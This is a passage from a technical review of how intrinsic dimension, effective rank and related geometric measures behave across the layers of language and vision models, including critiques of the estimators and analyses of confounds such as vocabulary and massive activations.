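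Joshi and colleagues also tested at which layer each model settled on an answer, by converting the residual stream at every layer into a prediction. On science questions, the sharpest gain in accuracy always came after the peak in dimension. The dimension rose and fell this way only where a model did clearly better than the baseline. But when the Pythia models did arithmetic without answer options, accuracy in the larger models began to rise just after the dimension reached a low point. Joshi and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

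The last layer's dimension was much more weakly linked to overall accuracy than in image classifiers. Within the LLaMA family, models with a lower dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate, but this correlation varied greatly in strength between datasets. The correlation disappeared when Joshi and colleagues considered only the models that beat the baseline. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally lowered the final dimension. In the arithmetic test, it usually improved accuracy too, although the smaller models became less accurate after a certain number of examples.

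### Estimates along reasoning traces

The dimension can change differently across layers when a model writes out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues pooled activations from Qwen3-8B's mathematics solutions and found that the dimension drops in the middle layers, where other studies find a peak.

They nevertheless interpret the middle layers much as Cheng and colleagues do. They also gave the model patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. In the middle layers, the activations for the two vocabularies became more alike, and a classifier trained on one vocabulary was better at recognising the rule in the other, while individual words became harder to identify. So one group associates abstract processing with a high dimension and the other with a low one. These results need not conflict, because the two estimates come from different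 kinds of sample, but they do mean that a high or low dimension is not in itself a sign of abstraction.

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, also recorded the last token's activation at every step of generation. The estimated dimension fell rapidly with depth, often to below ten. It rose when the prompts covered more types of question, so it partly reflects how varied the questions are. Models with lower estimates did not reliably reason better, and some with the lowest estimates reasoned worse.

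Ma and colleagues therefore combined the dimension with two other quantities, in the score

log(D) · V / e^(εd),

where d is the dimension along the traces, V measures how much information the traces carry, D is the dimension of the model's fixed token embeddings, and ε is a constant. The score ranked models in nearly the same order as published benchmarks did, with rank correlations above 0.9. This makes it a possible substitute for some testing, but the comparison was between finished models and does not show that low-dimensional traces cause good reasoning.

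*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that the dimension stays constant from one reasoning step to the next, so it may change less over a reasoning trace than it does from layer to layer.

### Accuracy, agreement between models and brain recordings

In image models, low dimension is associated with alignment to brain activity and to other models, as well as with accuracy. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared many vision models with brain scans of people looking at natural photographs. They reduced each model's representation to 300 principal components and fitted a linear regression to predict activity in each small brain region. They used the same method to predict one model's representation from another's.

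Models with a lower dimension were more accurate on ImageNet, more similar to the most accurate model, and better at predicting activity in a visual area that responds to bodies. The main estimates used MLE with 100 neighbours. The correlations weakened as the neighbourhoods grew. Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis within groups of 1,000 neighbouring images to check whether sample size alone explained this, and the correlations held.

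They also found that larger models and models with more training data had lower dimensions. Scale may therefore make models more accurate, more similar to other good models and lower in dimension, without the lower dimension contributing to the other two. By contrast, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported in 2024 that networks predicted responses in visual cortex better when their representations had a higher dimension. But they used a linear measure based on the spread of variance, not an estimate of intrinsic dimension.

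Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found a strong correspondence between a layer's dimension and how well it predicts brain responses to language, with high-dimensional layers predicting best. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used language-model representations of image captions to predict brain activity during vision, and found that the layers that predict best instead come after a phase of high dimension.

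These findings are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who compared many vision models with one another, whereas the language studies compared the layers within a model. A good model could have a lower dimension than a poor one and still be most useful at the layer where its own dimension peaks. All of these results are correlations. To test whether the dimension itself matters, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues suggest limiting the dimension of individual layers while a model processes text.

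## Why the estimates may not measure the true dimension

Published estimates of intrinsic dimension rise through the early layers of a network, but Schulte and Rügamer proved that, under mild conditions, a layer cannot raise the true dimension of its input. They conclude that the usual estimates do not track the true dimension, so a layer with a higher estimate need not have a higher dimension. How much this undermines the published results depends on which activations one measures, and on whether one wants the dimension at vanishingly small distances or at the distances between actual data points.

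### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

The proof uses a limit on how far a layer can stretch distances. A function f is Lipschitz if some finite number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. Two inputs one unit apart then have outputs at most L units apart. Matrix multiplication, convolution, the usual activation functions, pooling, normalisation and residual addition all have this property, and so does any chain of them.

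Pointwise dimension describes how fast the probability P(r) of finding data within distance r of a point x shrinks with r. A Lipschitz layer sends everything within r of x to somewhere within L·r of f(x). If Q is the corresponding probability for the outputs, then

Q(L·r) ≥ P(r).

Suppose P(r) shrinks like r^d and Q(r) like r^e. The stretching factor L only multiplies the left side by a constant. If e were larger than d, the left side would therefore shrink faster than the right, and the inequality would fail for small enough r. So e is at most d.

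A layer can flatten a sheet into a line, but it cannot turn a line into a sheet, because it can stretch distances by only a finite factor. Some continuous curves fill a whole square, but they stretch some tiny distances by an unlimited factor.

The argument applies at each point separately, so the data need not lie on a single manifold. Schulte and Rügamer also estimated the dimension separately for seven ImageNet categories in several convolutional networks. The estimates still rose, so mixing different kinds of image does not explain the conflict.

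Self-attention needs an extra condition, which is that its inputs are bounded. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that no finite L works for standard attention if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. When one token's vector is zero, the output's sensitivity to that token can grow with the variance of the other tokens' vectors, which has no upper limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that a finite L exists for bounded inputs, although the known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors. Real language models meet this condition because they have a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length.

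### What the theorem means for language models

The theorem covers everything that one layer passes to the next, but not each part separately. In a convolutional network, researchers usually measure a layer's whole activation, which the network computes from the whole activation of an earlier layer. In a language model, they usually measure only the last token's activation, which attention computes from the activations of all the tokens so far. The dimension of the last token's activations can therefore rise as information arrives from the rest of the prompt.

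Vision transformers show most clearly that the dimension of a single token's activations can rise between layers. Many have a special token that collects information about the image. It starts as the same vector for every image, so its activations at the input are a single point, with dimension zero. After the first attention block they differ between images, so their dimension can be higher. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem only prevents the last token in a language model from having a higher dimension than all of the prompt's embeddings together. Rising last-token estimates do not by themselves contradict it, although Schulte and Rügamer treat them as a contradiction.

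They have another result that does apply to single tokens. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so one could list all possible finite prompts one after another. Each prompt gives one activation per token at each layer, so one could list all the possible activations too. The set of possible activations is therefore countable, and every countable set has dimension zero.

The definition of pointwise dimension gives the same answer. Suppose a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, and no other prompt's activation lies within 0.1 of its own. P(r) is then one in a billion for every r up to 0.1. The ratio ln P(r) / ln r is 9 at r = 10⁻¹, 1 at r = 10⁻⁹ and 0.1 at r = 10⁻⁹⁰, so its limit is zero.

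By this definition, every layer of every language model has dimension zero, trained or not, so an estimate of 10 or 20 does not measure dimension in this sense. But a quantity that is always zero can't distinguish one layer from another, which is a reason to doubt that the strict definition is the useful one. Digital photographs would also have dimension zero, because pixels take finitely many values. Schulte and Rügamer answer that pixels approximate light, which varies continuously, whereas nothing lies between two tokens. Someone who believes that continuous factors underlie text, as in the statistical model of Whiteley and colleagues, could make a similar argument about language.

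### What drives the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer then examined what the estimates do reflect, using the last-token activations of Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In all three models, neighbouring activations move apart from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to one and raises the estimate. For example, if a point's first two neighbours are 10 and 11 units away, the ratio is 1.10 and the TwoNN estimate from that point alone is 1/ln 1.10, or 10.5. Adding 10 units to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.05 and raises the estimate to 20.5. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grow slightly faster than the distances to near ones, and the estimates fall a little.

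The activation vectors also get longer, and their average length closely follows the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model adds each prompt's context to its last token, which moves the activations into different regions, increasing both lengths and distances. But longer vectors alone cannot explain the profile, because multiplying every activation by the same number leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. And in convolutional networks, the lengths tend to shrink with depth, while the estimated dimension still rises and then falls.

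Neither width nor cosine similarity explains the change between layers. All three language models have 4,096 numbers per activation in every layer. The average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two activations point in the same direction, stays around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia, excluding the last layer, where a final normalisation changes the activations drastically.

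The best match was the entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum, which measures how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. After subtracting the average activation, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the total variance along the principal directions. The von Neumann entropy is

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

The entropy is zero if all the variance lies along one direction, and ln m if the variance is split equally among m directions. Effective rank is a closely related measure. In the three language models, the entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell later, much like the estimated dimension. The two profiles also resembled each other in convolutional networks and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose reading the dimension profiles as changes in the spread of variance. Their theorem does not rule out such changes, since a layer can stretch some directions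 more than others.

The evidence for this link is that the plots of entropy and estimated dimension look similar, but the two quantities can differ. For example, a single curve that winds through 100 directions has a high entropy but a dimension of one. Linear measures also don't always follow the estimates, since the PCA profile that Ansuini and colleagues measured hardly changed with training.

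### A strip that looks like a line

Even where the theorem fully applies, as in convolutional networks, it describes the limit as the radius shrinks to zero. The estimators use distances between data points, which may be much larger than some of the variation in the data.

A flat strip 1,000 units long and 0.01 wide is two-dimensional, but if 1,000 points are scattered over it at random, TwoNN gives an estimate of about one. This is because a point's nearest neighbour is typically about half a unit away along the strip, and the width adds almost nothing to that distance. A layer that multiplies the width by 10,000 is Lipschitz, with L = 10,000, and leaves the true dimension at two. But the strip is now 100 units wide, so the nearest neighbour is typically about five units away and can lie in any direction, and the estimate rises to close to two.

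Shrinking the length 100-fold and stretching the width 100-fold would not change the estimate, because it depends only on ratios of distances. Finding both dimensions of the original strip from distances would require neighbours much closer than 0.01 units. Reducing the typical spacing to a tenth of the width would take about 10 million points.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) use a stretched manifold of this kind in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* to explain why estimates can rise with depth when the true dimension does not. They trained convolutional networks on an artificial classification task built from nested rules, and the estimated dimension fell steadily with depth. They think it never rose because their data had no irrelevant or noisy directions for the first layers to remove.

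In Ansuini and colleagues' brightness experiment, brightness would be the long direction of the strip. *Prune and distill* (2022) found a similar rise and fall in rat visual cortex, where TwoNN estimates rose from the primary visual area, V1, to area LI, then fell in the next area, LL.

The strip also raises a problem for a test that Schulte and Rügamer propose. They suggest that a reliable estimator's estimates should, at a minimum, never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. A method based on neighbour distances would fail this test on the strip unless it had millions of points. A method that counted every variation, however small, would pass, but it would also count noise.

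### What the estimates can still show

At a nonzero radius, an estimate roughly describes how many directions vary enough to affect the distances between neighbours. This number can rise from layer to layer without contradicting the theorem. It also depends on the scale, and the best scale may differ between layers. For the speech model WavLM, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* used one neighbourhood size in the first third of the layers and a smaller one in the rest, because the estimates behaved differently in the two groups.

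The way estimates rise and fall across layers seems more reliable than their values. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, accept the theorem and still use profiles to study the geometry of layers. Their method combines the distances to a point's neighbours with the angles between them, and compares both with simulated data of known dimension. In four pretrained convolutional networks, estimates from one version rose and fell much like those from TwoNN and MLE. Another version, which handles the average angle differently, gave estimates 100 to 214 dimensions lower at the peak.

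Huang and colleagues traced a similar gap to differences in vector length. They generated artificial data with a true dimension of 70, in which some points were much farther from the centre than others. The estimate was 22.8 without a correction for the average angle and 66.7 with it. When they instead removed the differences in length, the uncorrected method gave 71.9. Activations also vary in length, so estimates of their dimension can be far off even when the profile looks familiar.

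There is also evidence that the estimates reflect something systematic about the text. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate dimension for each text excerpt in Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B, mainly using an estimator based on angles and volumes. They looked for each excerpt's neighbours in one fixed set of 15,000 other excerpts. They tried to predict the estimates from 46 features, such as sentence length, parts of speech, the depth of the grammatical structure and word frequency.

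The features accounted for 44% to 55% of the variation between excerpts in the middle layers and about 25% in the early layers. Leaving out word frequency made almost no difference, and leaving out the number and length of sentences and words lowered the middle-layer figures by only two or three percentage points. A model using 46 common words as features accounted for at most 32% of the variation. Other lexical differences could still contribute, but these controls make it unlikely that the estimates mainly reflect text length or rare words.

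Each of these estimates used the nearest 1,000 of the 15,000 excerpts, because smaller neighbourhoods gave unstable results. Domenichelli and colleagues warn that a stable estimate is not necessarily local. A neighbourhood containing a fifteenth of the reference data may poorly represent a point's immediate surroundings.

### How vocabulary changes the estimate

The reversal that Osman and colleagues found between nouns and prepositions came from the number of different words that ended the passages. To study this effect, they kept the total at 10,000 passages and varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000, dividing the passages equally among the nouns.

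Let N be the number of passages and n the number of different nouns, so that each noun has m = N/n passages. Each activation then has m − 1 others in the cluster for its final word, so once k reaches m, at least one of its k nearest neighbours must come from another noun. The change therefore begins at

n = N/k,

which is about 78 nouns for N = 10,000 and k = 128. GRIDE compares the k-th neighbour with the one at k/2, so the change is complete only when k/2 also reaches m, at about 156 nouns.

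| Different nouns | Passages per noun | Of 128 neighbours, how many must end in another noun |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 0 |
| 50 | 200 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 250 | 40 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 119 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 128 |

With fewer than 78 nouns, the estimate mostly measures how the activation for one noun varies with its context, and adding nouns lowers it. Osman and colleagues suggest that it falls because each noun then has fewer passages, which cover less of its range of contexts. With more than 156 nouns, the estimate measures how the nouns differ from one another, and adding nouns raises it by smaller and smaller amounts.

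In the unmatched comparison, nouns averaged about four passages each and prepositions about 230. At k = 128, the noun estimate therefore reflected differences between words, while much of the preposition estimate reflected variation within a word. The matched samples had 400 passages per word, so both estimates reflected variation within words.

The change began at the predicted point in all eight models that Osman and colleagues tested: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The formula, which has no fitted parameters, also held for MLE and for a sample that mixed nouns with other parts of speech. All the text came from English Wikipedia.

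Osman and colleagues checked the clustering by counting how many of an activation's m − 1 nearest neighbours ended in the same word. In Qwen3-8B, nearly all of them did in the early and middle layers, but only 20% to 40% did in the last layers for the most varied vocabularies. When n is near N/k, this loosening of the clusters produces a sharp second peak late in the network, and they consider that peak an artefact. Cheng and colleagues had also reported a second peak near the output, and whether vocabulary contributed to it is worth checking. The broader peak in the middle layers appears on both sides of n = N/k, so it is probably not caused by vocabulary alone.

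### Comparing right and wrong answers

The same problem affects comparisons between a model's failures and its successes. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) reported that wrong answers have a higher dimension than right ones. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, TwoNN gave 15.45 for wrong answers and 10.10 for right ones. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the estimates were closer, at 17.79 for wrong answers and 16.21 for right ones.

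Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to detect individual wrong answers from Llama-2 models. They took 2,000 answers from each of four question sets and applied a corrected form of MLE, with 500 neighbours, to the last token of each answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a wrong answer had a higher estimate than a right one about 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best uncertainty measure they compared it with reached 69%, so the estimate is useful for detecting wrong answers, whatever makes it higher for them.

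It is less clear that being wrong gives answers a more complex geometry, because wrong answers might just end in a wider variety of words. The TwoNN comparison used 1,000 samples, and TwoNN has k = 2, so by the formula N/k, what the estimate measures should change at about 500 different final words. If the right answers had fewer than 500 and the wrong answers had more, the two estimates would measure different things. This threshold is approximate because the formula assumes that all words are equally common, which is unlikely for real answers.

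One check by Yin and colleagues counts partly against this explanation. When they took each answer's neighbours from answers to a different set of questions, detection was nearly as good, at 72% to 77%. The difference therefore does not depend only on how much the wrong answers vary among themselves. But an answer ending in a common word would still have more neighbours with the same ending, so vocabulary could affect its estimate in this test too.

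Yin and colleagues found that the estimate falls as k, the number of neighbours used, increases, and that for the same k it is lower in a larger dataset. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its right answers outnumber its wrong ones four to one, so the estimates for the two groups could differ because of size alone. A fair comparison would use the same k and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with similar lengths and the same mix of final words. The analyst could then count, in each group, how many of an answer's neighbours share its final word.

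If a difference remained after these controls, it would show that wrong answers vary in more or fewer directions than right ones, but not which directions those are. Factual errors and malicious advice could each have an estimated dimension of 12 and still lie in entirely separate parts of activation space.

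## How many linear directions the residual stream uses

Neighbour-distance estimates put the intrinsic dimension of most language-model layers at a few dozen or less. Counts of linear directions range from one or two to more than 3,600. Some of this variation comes from real differences between layers and models, but much of it depends on the formula researchers use, the tokens they include and whether they remove outliers.

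### Three counts from one spectrum

PCA takes its directions from the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal directions, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. Dividing every eigenvalue by their total gives the shares p₁, p₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Researchers commonly turn this list, the spectrum, into a single number in one of three ways:

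- The 90% count is the smallest k for which p₁ + … + p_k is at least 0.9.
- The participation ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ², which equals 1 / Σp².
- The effective rank is e^S, where S = −Σ p ln p is the von Neumann entropy.

If m directions share the variance equally, the participation ratio and the effective rank are both m, and the 90% count is about 0.9m. With an uneven spectrum, the three measures can differ a lot. Suppose the first of 100 directions has half the variance and the other 99 share the rest equally, with about 0.00505 each. Reaching 90% takes another 0.4, or 80 of the small directions, so the 90% count is 81. The participation ratio is 1 / (0.25 + 99 × 0.00505²), or about 4. The entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln 198 = 2.99, so the effective rank is about 20.

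The participation ratio is low because it squares each direction's share of the variance, so directions with small shares contribute very little. Reaching 90% of the variance takes most of those directions, which makes the 90% count high.

"Effective rank" has two definitions. Some papers calculate the shares from variances, and others from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. Taking square roots makes the spectrum more even, which in this example raises the effective rank from 20 to 88.

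### Attention outputs and the rest of the stream

Wang, Ge and colleagues used the singular-value version in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025). They collected 10 million activations at each of three places: the attention block's output, the MLP block's output, and the residual stream after the layer. The main models were GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the text included web pages, code and scientific papers.

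Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the ambient dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and residual streams. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank was about 2,500 for the attention output and 3,600 for the residual stream, out of 4,096 dimensions.

The proposed explanation involves the output projection, the matrix through which an attention block writes to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads per layer, and each can write to 128 dimensions. Together they could fill all 4,096, but only if no two heads overlapped. Wang and colleagues argue that overlap is inevitable, and they found that the matrix also shrinks some directions much more than others. The heads' combined output is spread over fewer directions after the projection than before it.

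The pattern has exceptions. The residual stream of Qwen3-8B had an effective rank of 2,000 on computer code, below the attention output's 2,410. On ordinary mixed text, the residual stream of Qwen3-4B was also the lowest of the three, at 990.

Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions Llama-3.1-8B needs to predict text well. They kept only the top principal directions at one place in the model and measured how well it still predicted text, on a scale from 0% (activation deleted) to 100% (normal performance). Reaching 99% on this scale required 39.1% of the directions for the attention output, 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9%, or nearly 4,000 directions, for the residual stream.

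### How one token can dominate the count

Before computing these ranks, Wang and colleagues removed activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. This filtering matters because many language models give one token, usually the first, a far longer activation than the others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these "massive activations" to a single layer, where the first token's activation suddenly grows and becomes nearly the same for every input.

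Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a token must lower the count. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others in the prompt. If one measures every activation along the first token's direction, the squares add up to M + αR, where α is between 0 and 1 and depends on how closely the other tokens align with the first. The leading direction captures at least as much as any other, so its share is at least

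(M + αR) / (M + R).

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the first activation has length 1,000 while each of the others has length 1. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 999, so the leading direction has a share of at least 99.9%. If the other 999 activations were all at right angles to each other, they would have an effective rank of 999 by themselves. Adding the first activation would reduce the effective rank to about 1.01.

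In six models, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, the entropy dropped at the same depth at which the norm of the first token's activation grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which is called a massive activation. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first MLP block of Llama 3 8B from adding anything to that token, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the massive activation builds up in several stages, they had to block every stage to prevent the drop.

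They interpret the middle layers as a phase in which the model compresses its representations. But they found that αR was small compared with M in these layers, so the drop comes almost entirely from the length of one activation and is weak evidence that the other tokens occupy fewer directions.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of variance along the first principal direction in each layer of Pythia-160M, whose activations are 768-dimensional.

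| Place in the model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

In layer 4, one direction has 92% of the variance, so the 90% count is 1 and the participation ratio is about 1.15. The effective rank calculated from variances can't exceed 2, even if the remaining variance is spread evenly. Yet Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of 662 in the middle layer of the same model. They used singular values, which explains only part of the gap, because such a direction would limit even that version to about 520. The rest presumably comes from removing the outliers. The final normalisation rescales every activation to a similar length, which would explain why the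 dominant direction disappears there.

A single large coordinate has much the same effect as a single long activation. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation 100 times that of the others, and all of them vary independently. That coordinate accounts for 71% of the variance, so the participation ratio is 2 and the effective rank is about 20, but the 90% count is 2,687.

Studies that use only the last token of each prompt avoid the problem with the first token, but not the problem with large coordinates. This may be why entropy rose in the early layers in Schulte and Rügamer's last-token samples but fell when Queipo-de-Llano's group used all the tokens of a prompt. A low count of directions is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it includes and the norms of their activations.

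### Changes during training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective rank through training by comparing saved checkpoints of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They used last-token activations from the final layer for 15,000 web texts and calculated the shares from variances.

During training, the prediction error fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases. It collapsed in the short initial period while the learning rate was still rising, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank as variance concentrated along the leading directions. The same phases appeared in intermediate layers and in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, although OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

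Different abilities improved in different phases. The Pythia models' predictions became more like those of a simple model that looks up which word usually follows the last few, and were most similar near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions rose mostly during the later contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

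Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear model trained to sort inputs into classes. Some classes were much more common than others, and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions also hold for language models. When either condition was removed, the representations only expanded. With both in place, the model first learns to separate the common classes, which spreads its representations out. When it gets to the rare classes, it has no spare dimensions and has to reuse existing directions. The strongest directions also grow fastest, so the variance becomes more concentrated.

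Later training changed the effective rank too. In Tülu, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, it rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and again during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning that rewarded answers that could be automatically checked as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

After this last stage, the model was more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. A narrower range of answers would explain both the lower effective rank and the weaker result with many attempts. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and a fall in effective rank could accompany either better or worse performance.

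### How many directions pass on a disturbance

All these counts describe how activations vary. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, instead asked in how many directions a small disturbance to an early layer still has a noticeable effect at the end of the model. For each layer, they calculated the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each output number changes for a tiny change in each input number. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a disturbance changes as it passes through the model. The effective rank of the product, calculated from its squared singular values, measures how evenly the layers pass on disturbances in different directions.

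The effective rank was about 436 for the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For all layers together, it was 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers, and about 42 in OLMo 3 7B. In an untrained copy of OLMo, it was about 4,006 for the last layer and 326 for all layers together. So some of the narrowing happens without training, and training reduced OLMo's all-layer rank to about an eighth of its untrained value.

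Much of the narrowing in trained models seems to come from layers feeding one direction into another. Fernando and Guitchounts split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues, which describe stretching along individual directions, and a remainder that mixes directions. Removing the remainder raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling the remainder lowered it to 2.5.

They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions "survive end-to-end", and that this limits how many independent features a model can carry from input to output. That conclusion is too strong, because the effective rank can be low even when no direction is lost. Suppose each of 32 layers stretched the same direction by a factor of 1.2 and left the other 4,095 unchanged. That direction would end up 342 times longer and the effective rank would be about 1.5, but the others would arrive unchanged.

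The calculation also gave each layer a single token with no others to attend to, so it excludes any effect that travels through the rest of the prompt. Jacobians describe very small changes, whereas replacing one word with another may change activations far more. The results do show that the model amplifies disturbances in a few directions much more than in the others.

### Variance and influence

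A direction's effect on the output depends on how much activations vary along it and how strongly later layers respond. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A, and each unit changes the output by 0.01. A typical difference along A then changes the output by 0.1. If the standard deviation along direction B is 0.1 and each unit changes the output by 20, a typical difference along B changes the output by 2. PCA would rank A far above B because A has 10,000 times the variance, even though B has 20 times the effect on the output.

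*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the residual stream's variance after block 3. Keeping only those two ruined the model's predictions, so the predictions also depend on directions with much less variance. Most of the variance in the two dimensions probably comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few tokens. If so, the two dimensions mainly separate those tokens from the rest and contain little information about the text.

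In Mistral, the same paper compared the 128 leading principal directions with the 128 directions in the middle of the network that best predicted the final block's output. The two sets overlapped by 4%. By a common measure, two random sets of that size in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, so high variance barely indicated which directions predict the output.

Li and colleagues measured SciQ accuracy after removing the leading principal directions, and again after keeping only those directions. Each question has four answer options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

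| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 95.4% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

Removing the 50 directions with the most variance barely reduced the models' performance, but the models performed poorly with only those directions. The necessary information may be spread over hundreds of directions, or the models may store several copies of it, so these results do not show that some other small set of directions matters more.

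*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) supports the idea that influence is widely spread. At one early layer, disturbing the residual stream outside two narrow subspaces had 50 to 1,000 times the effect on the predicted next token of disturbing either subspace. But that effect is the total for thousands of directions. If 4,000 directions together had 200 times the effect of a ten-direction subspace, each would on average matter half as much as one of the ten.

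*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) chooses directions from the weights rather than from activations, by calculating which ones the attention heads write to and read from most strongly. PCA requires its directions to be at right angles, but the features a model represents may overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that PCA did worse than most other methods in a recent benchmark of steering and concept detection.

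*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its prompts describe a small structured situation, such as the values in a program's registers, before giving an instruction. The researchers trained an encoder to extract a 64-number code from the model's activation just before the instruction. This code, which they call an interface, predicts how the model will respond to many possible instructions.

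To test it, they transplanted the code from one prompt into another. A successful transplant changes the relevant answer to match the donor prompt without changing unrelated facts. They compared the interface with other subspaces, of the same size where possible. They worked mostly at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where each activation vector has 1,536 numbers. The results below are approximate.

| What they transplanted | Transplant score | Errors in unrelated facts |
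|---|---|---|
| Learned interface | 80 | 4% |
| Sparse features | 62 | 11–12% |
| Output-gradient directions | 54 | 15% |
| Principal components | not given | 19% |
| Random subspace | 41 | 27–28% |

Sparse features come from a network trained to break activations into many parts, few of which are active at once. Output-gradient directions are the directions in which a small change most affects the current answer. They did less damage to unrelated facts than principal components, which did less than random directions. Variance therefore helps somewhat in finding directions that matter for these tasks, but gradients are better. The gradient directions may do worse than the interface because they reflect the current answer, while the later instruction may require a different one.

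The interface had an advantage over PCA because Ma and colleagues trained it to predict the model's responses, which PCA never uses. Another subspace they tested, called J-space, scored about 82, statistically equivalent to the interface, so the interface is not the only set of directions that works. The researchers chose the code's size of 64, so it doesn't measure how many directions the model needs. After they corrected for multiple tests, only 7 of the 64 directions had a significant effect individually, and that count applies only to a few kinds of artificial problem.

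## Why a few coordinates can occupy many directions

A layer can have an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 20 and an effective rank in the thousands. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of dimension on the same last-token activations from Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. The intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, was around ten, but it took on the order of a thousand principal directions to cover 99% of the variance. The number of principal directions needed grew in proportion to model width, while the TwoNN estimate hardly changed.

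Part of the gap comes from how dimension is measured. A 99% variance threshold counts directions with very little variance, and sparse sampling lowers estimates of intrinsic dimension. The gap can also be real, because one quantity can trace a curve that bends through many directions, a model can store more features than it has dimensions, and activations can form many small regions that each vary in their own directions.

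### One number, many directions

Suppose a model represents a number as an angle θ and writes the cosine and sine of θ, 2θ, 3θ and so on along separate directions:

p(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos mθ, sin mθ).

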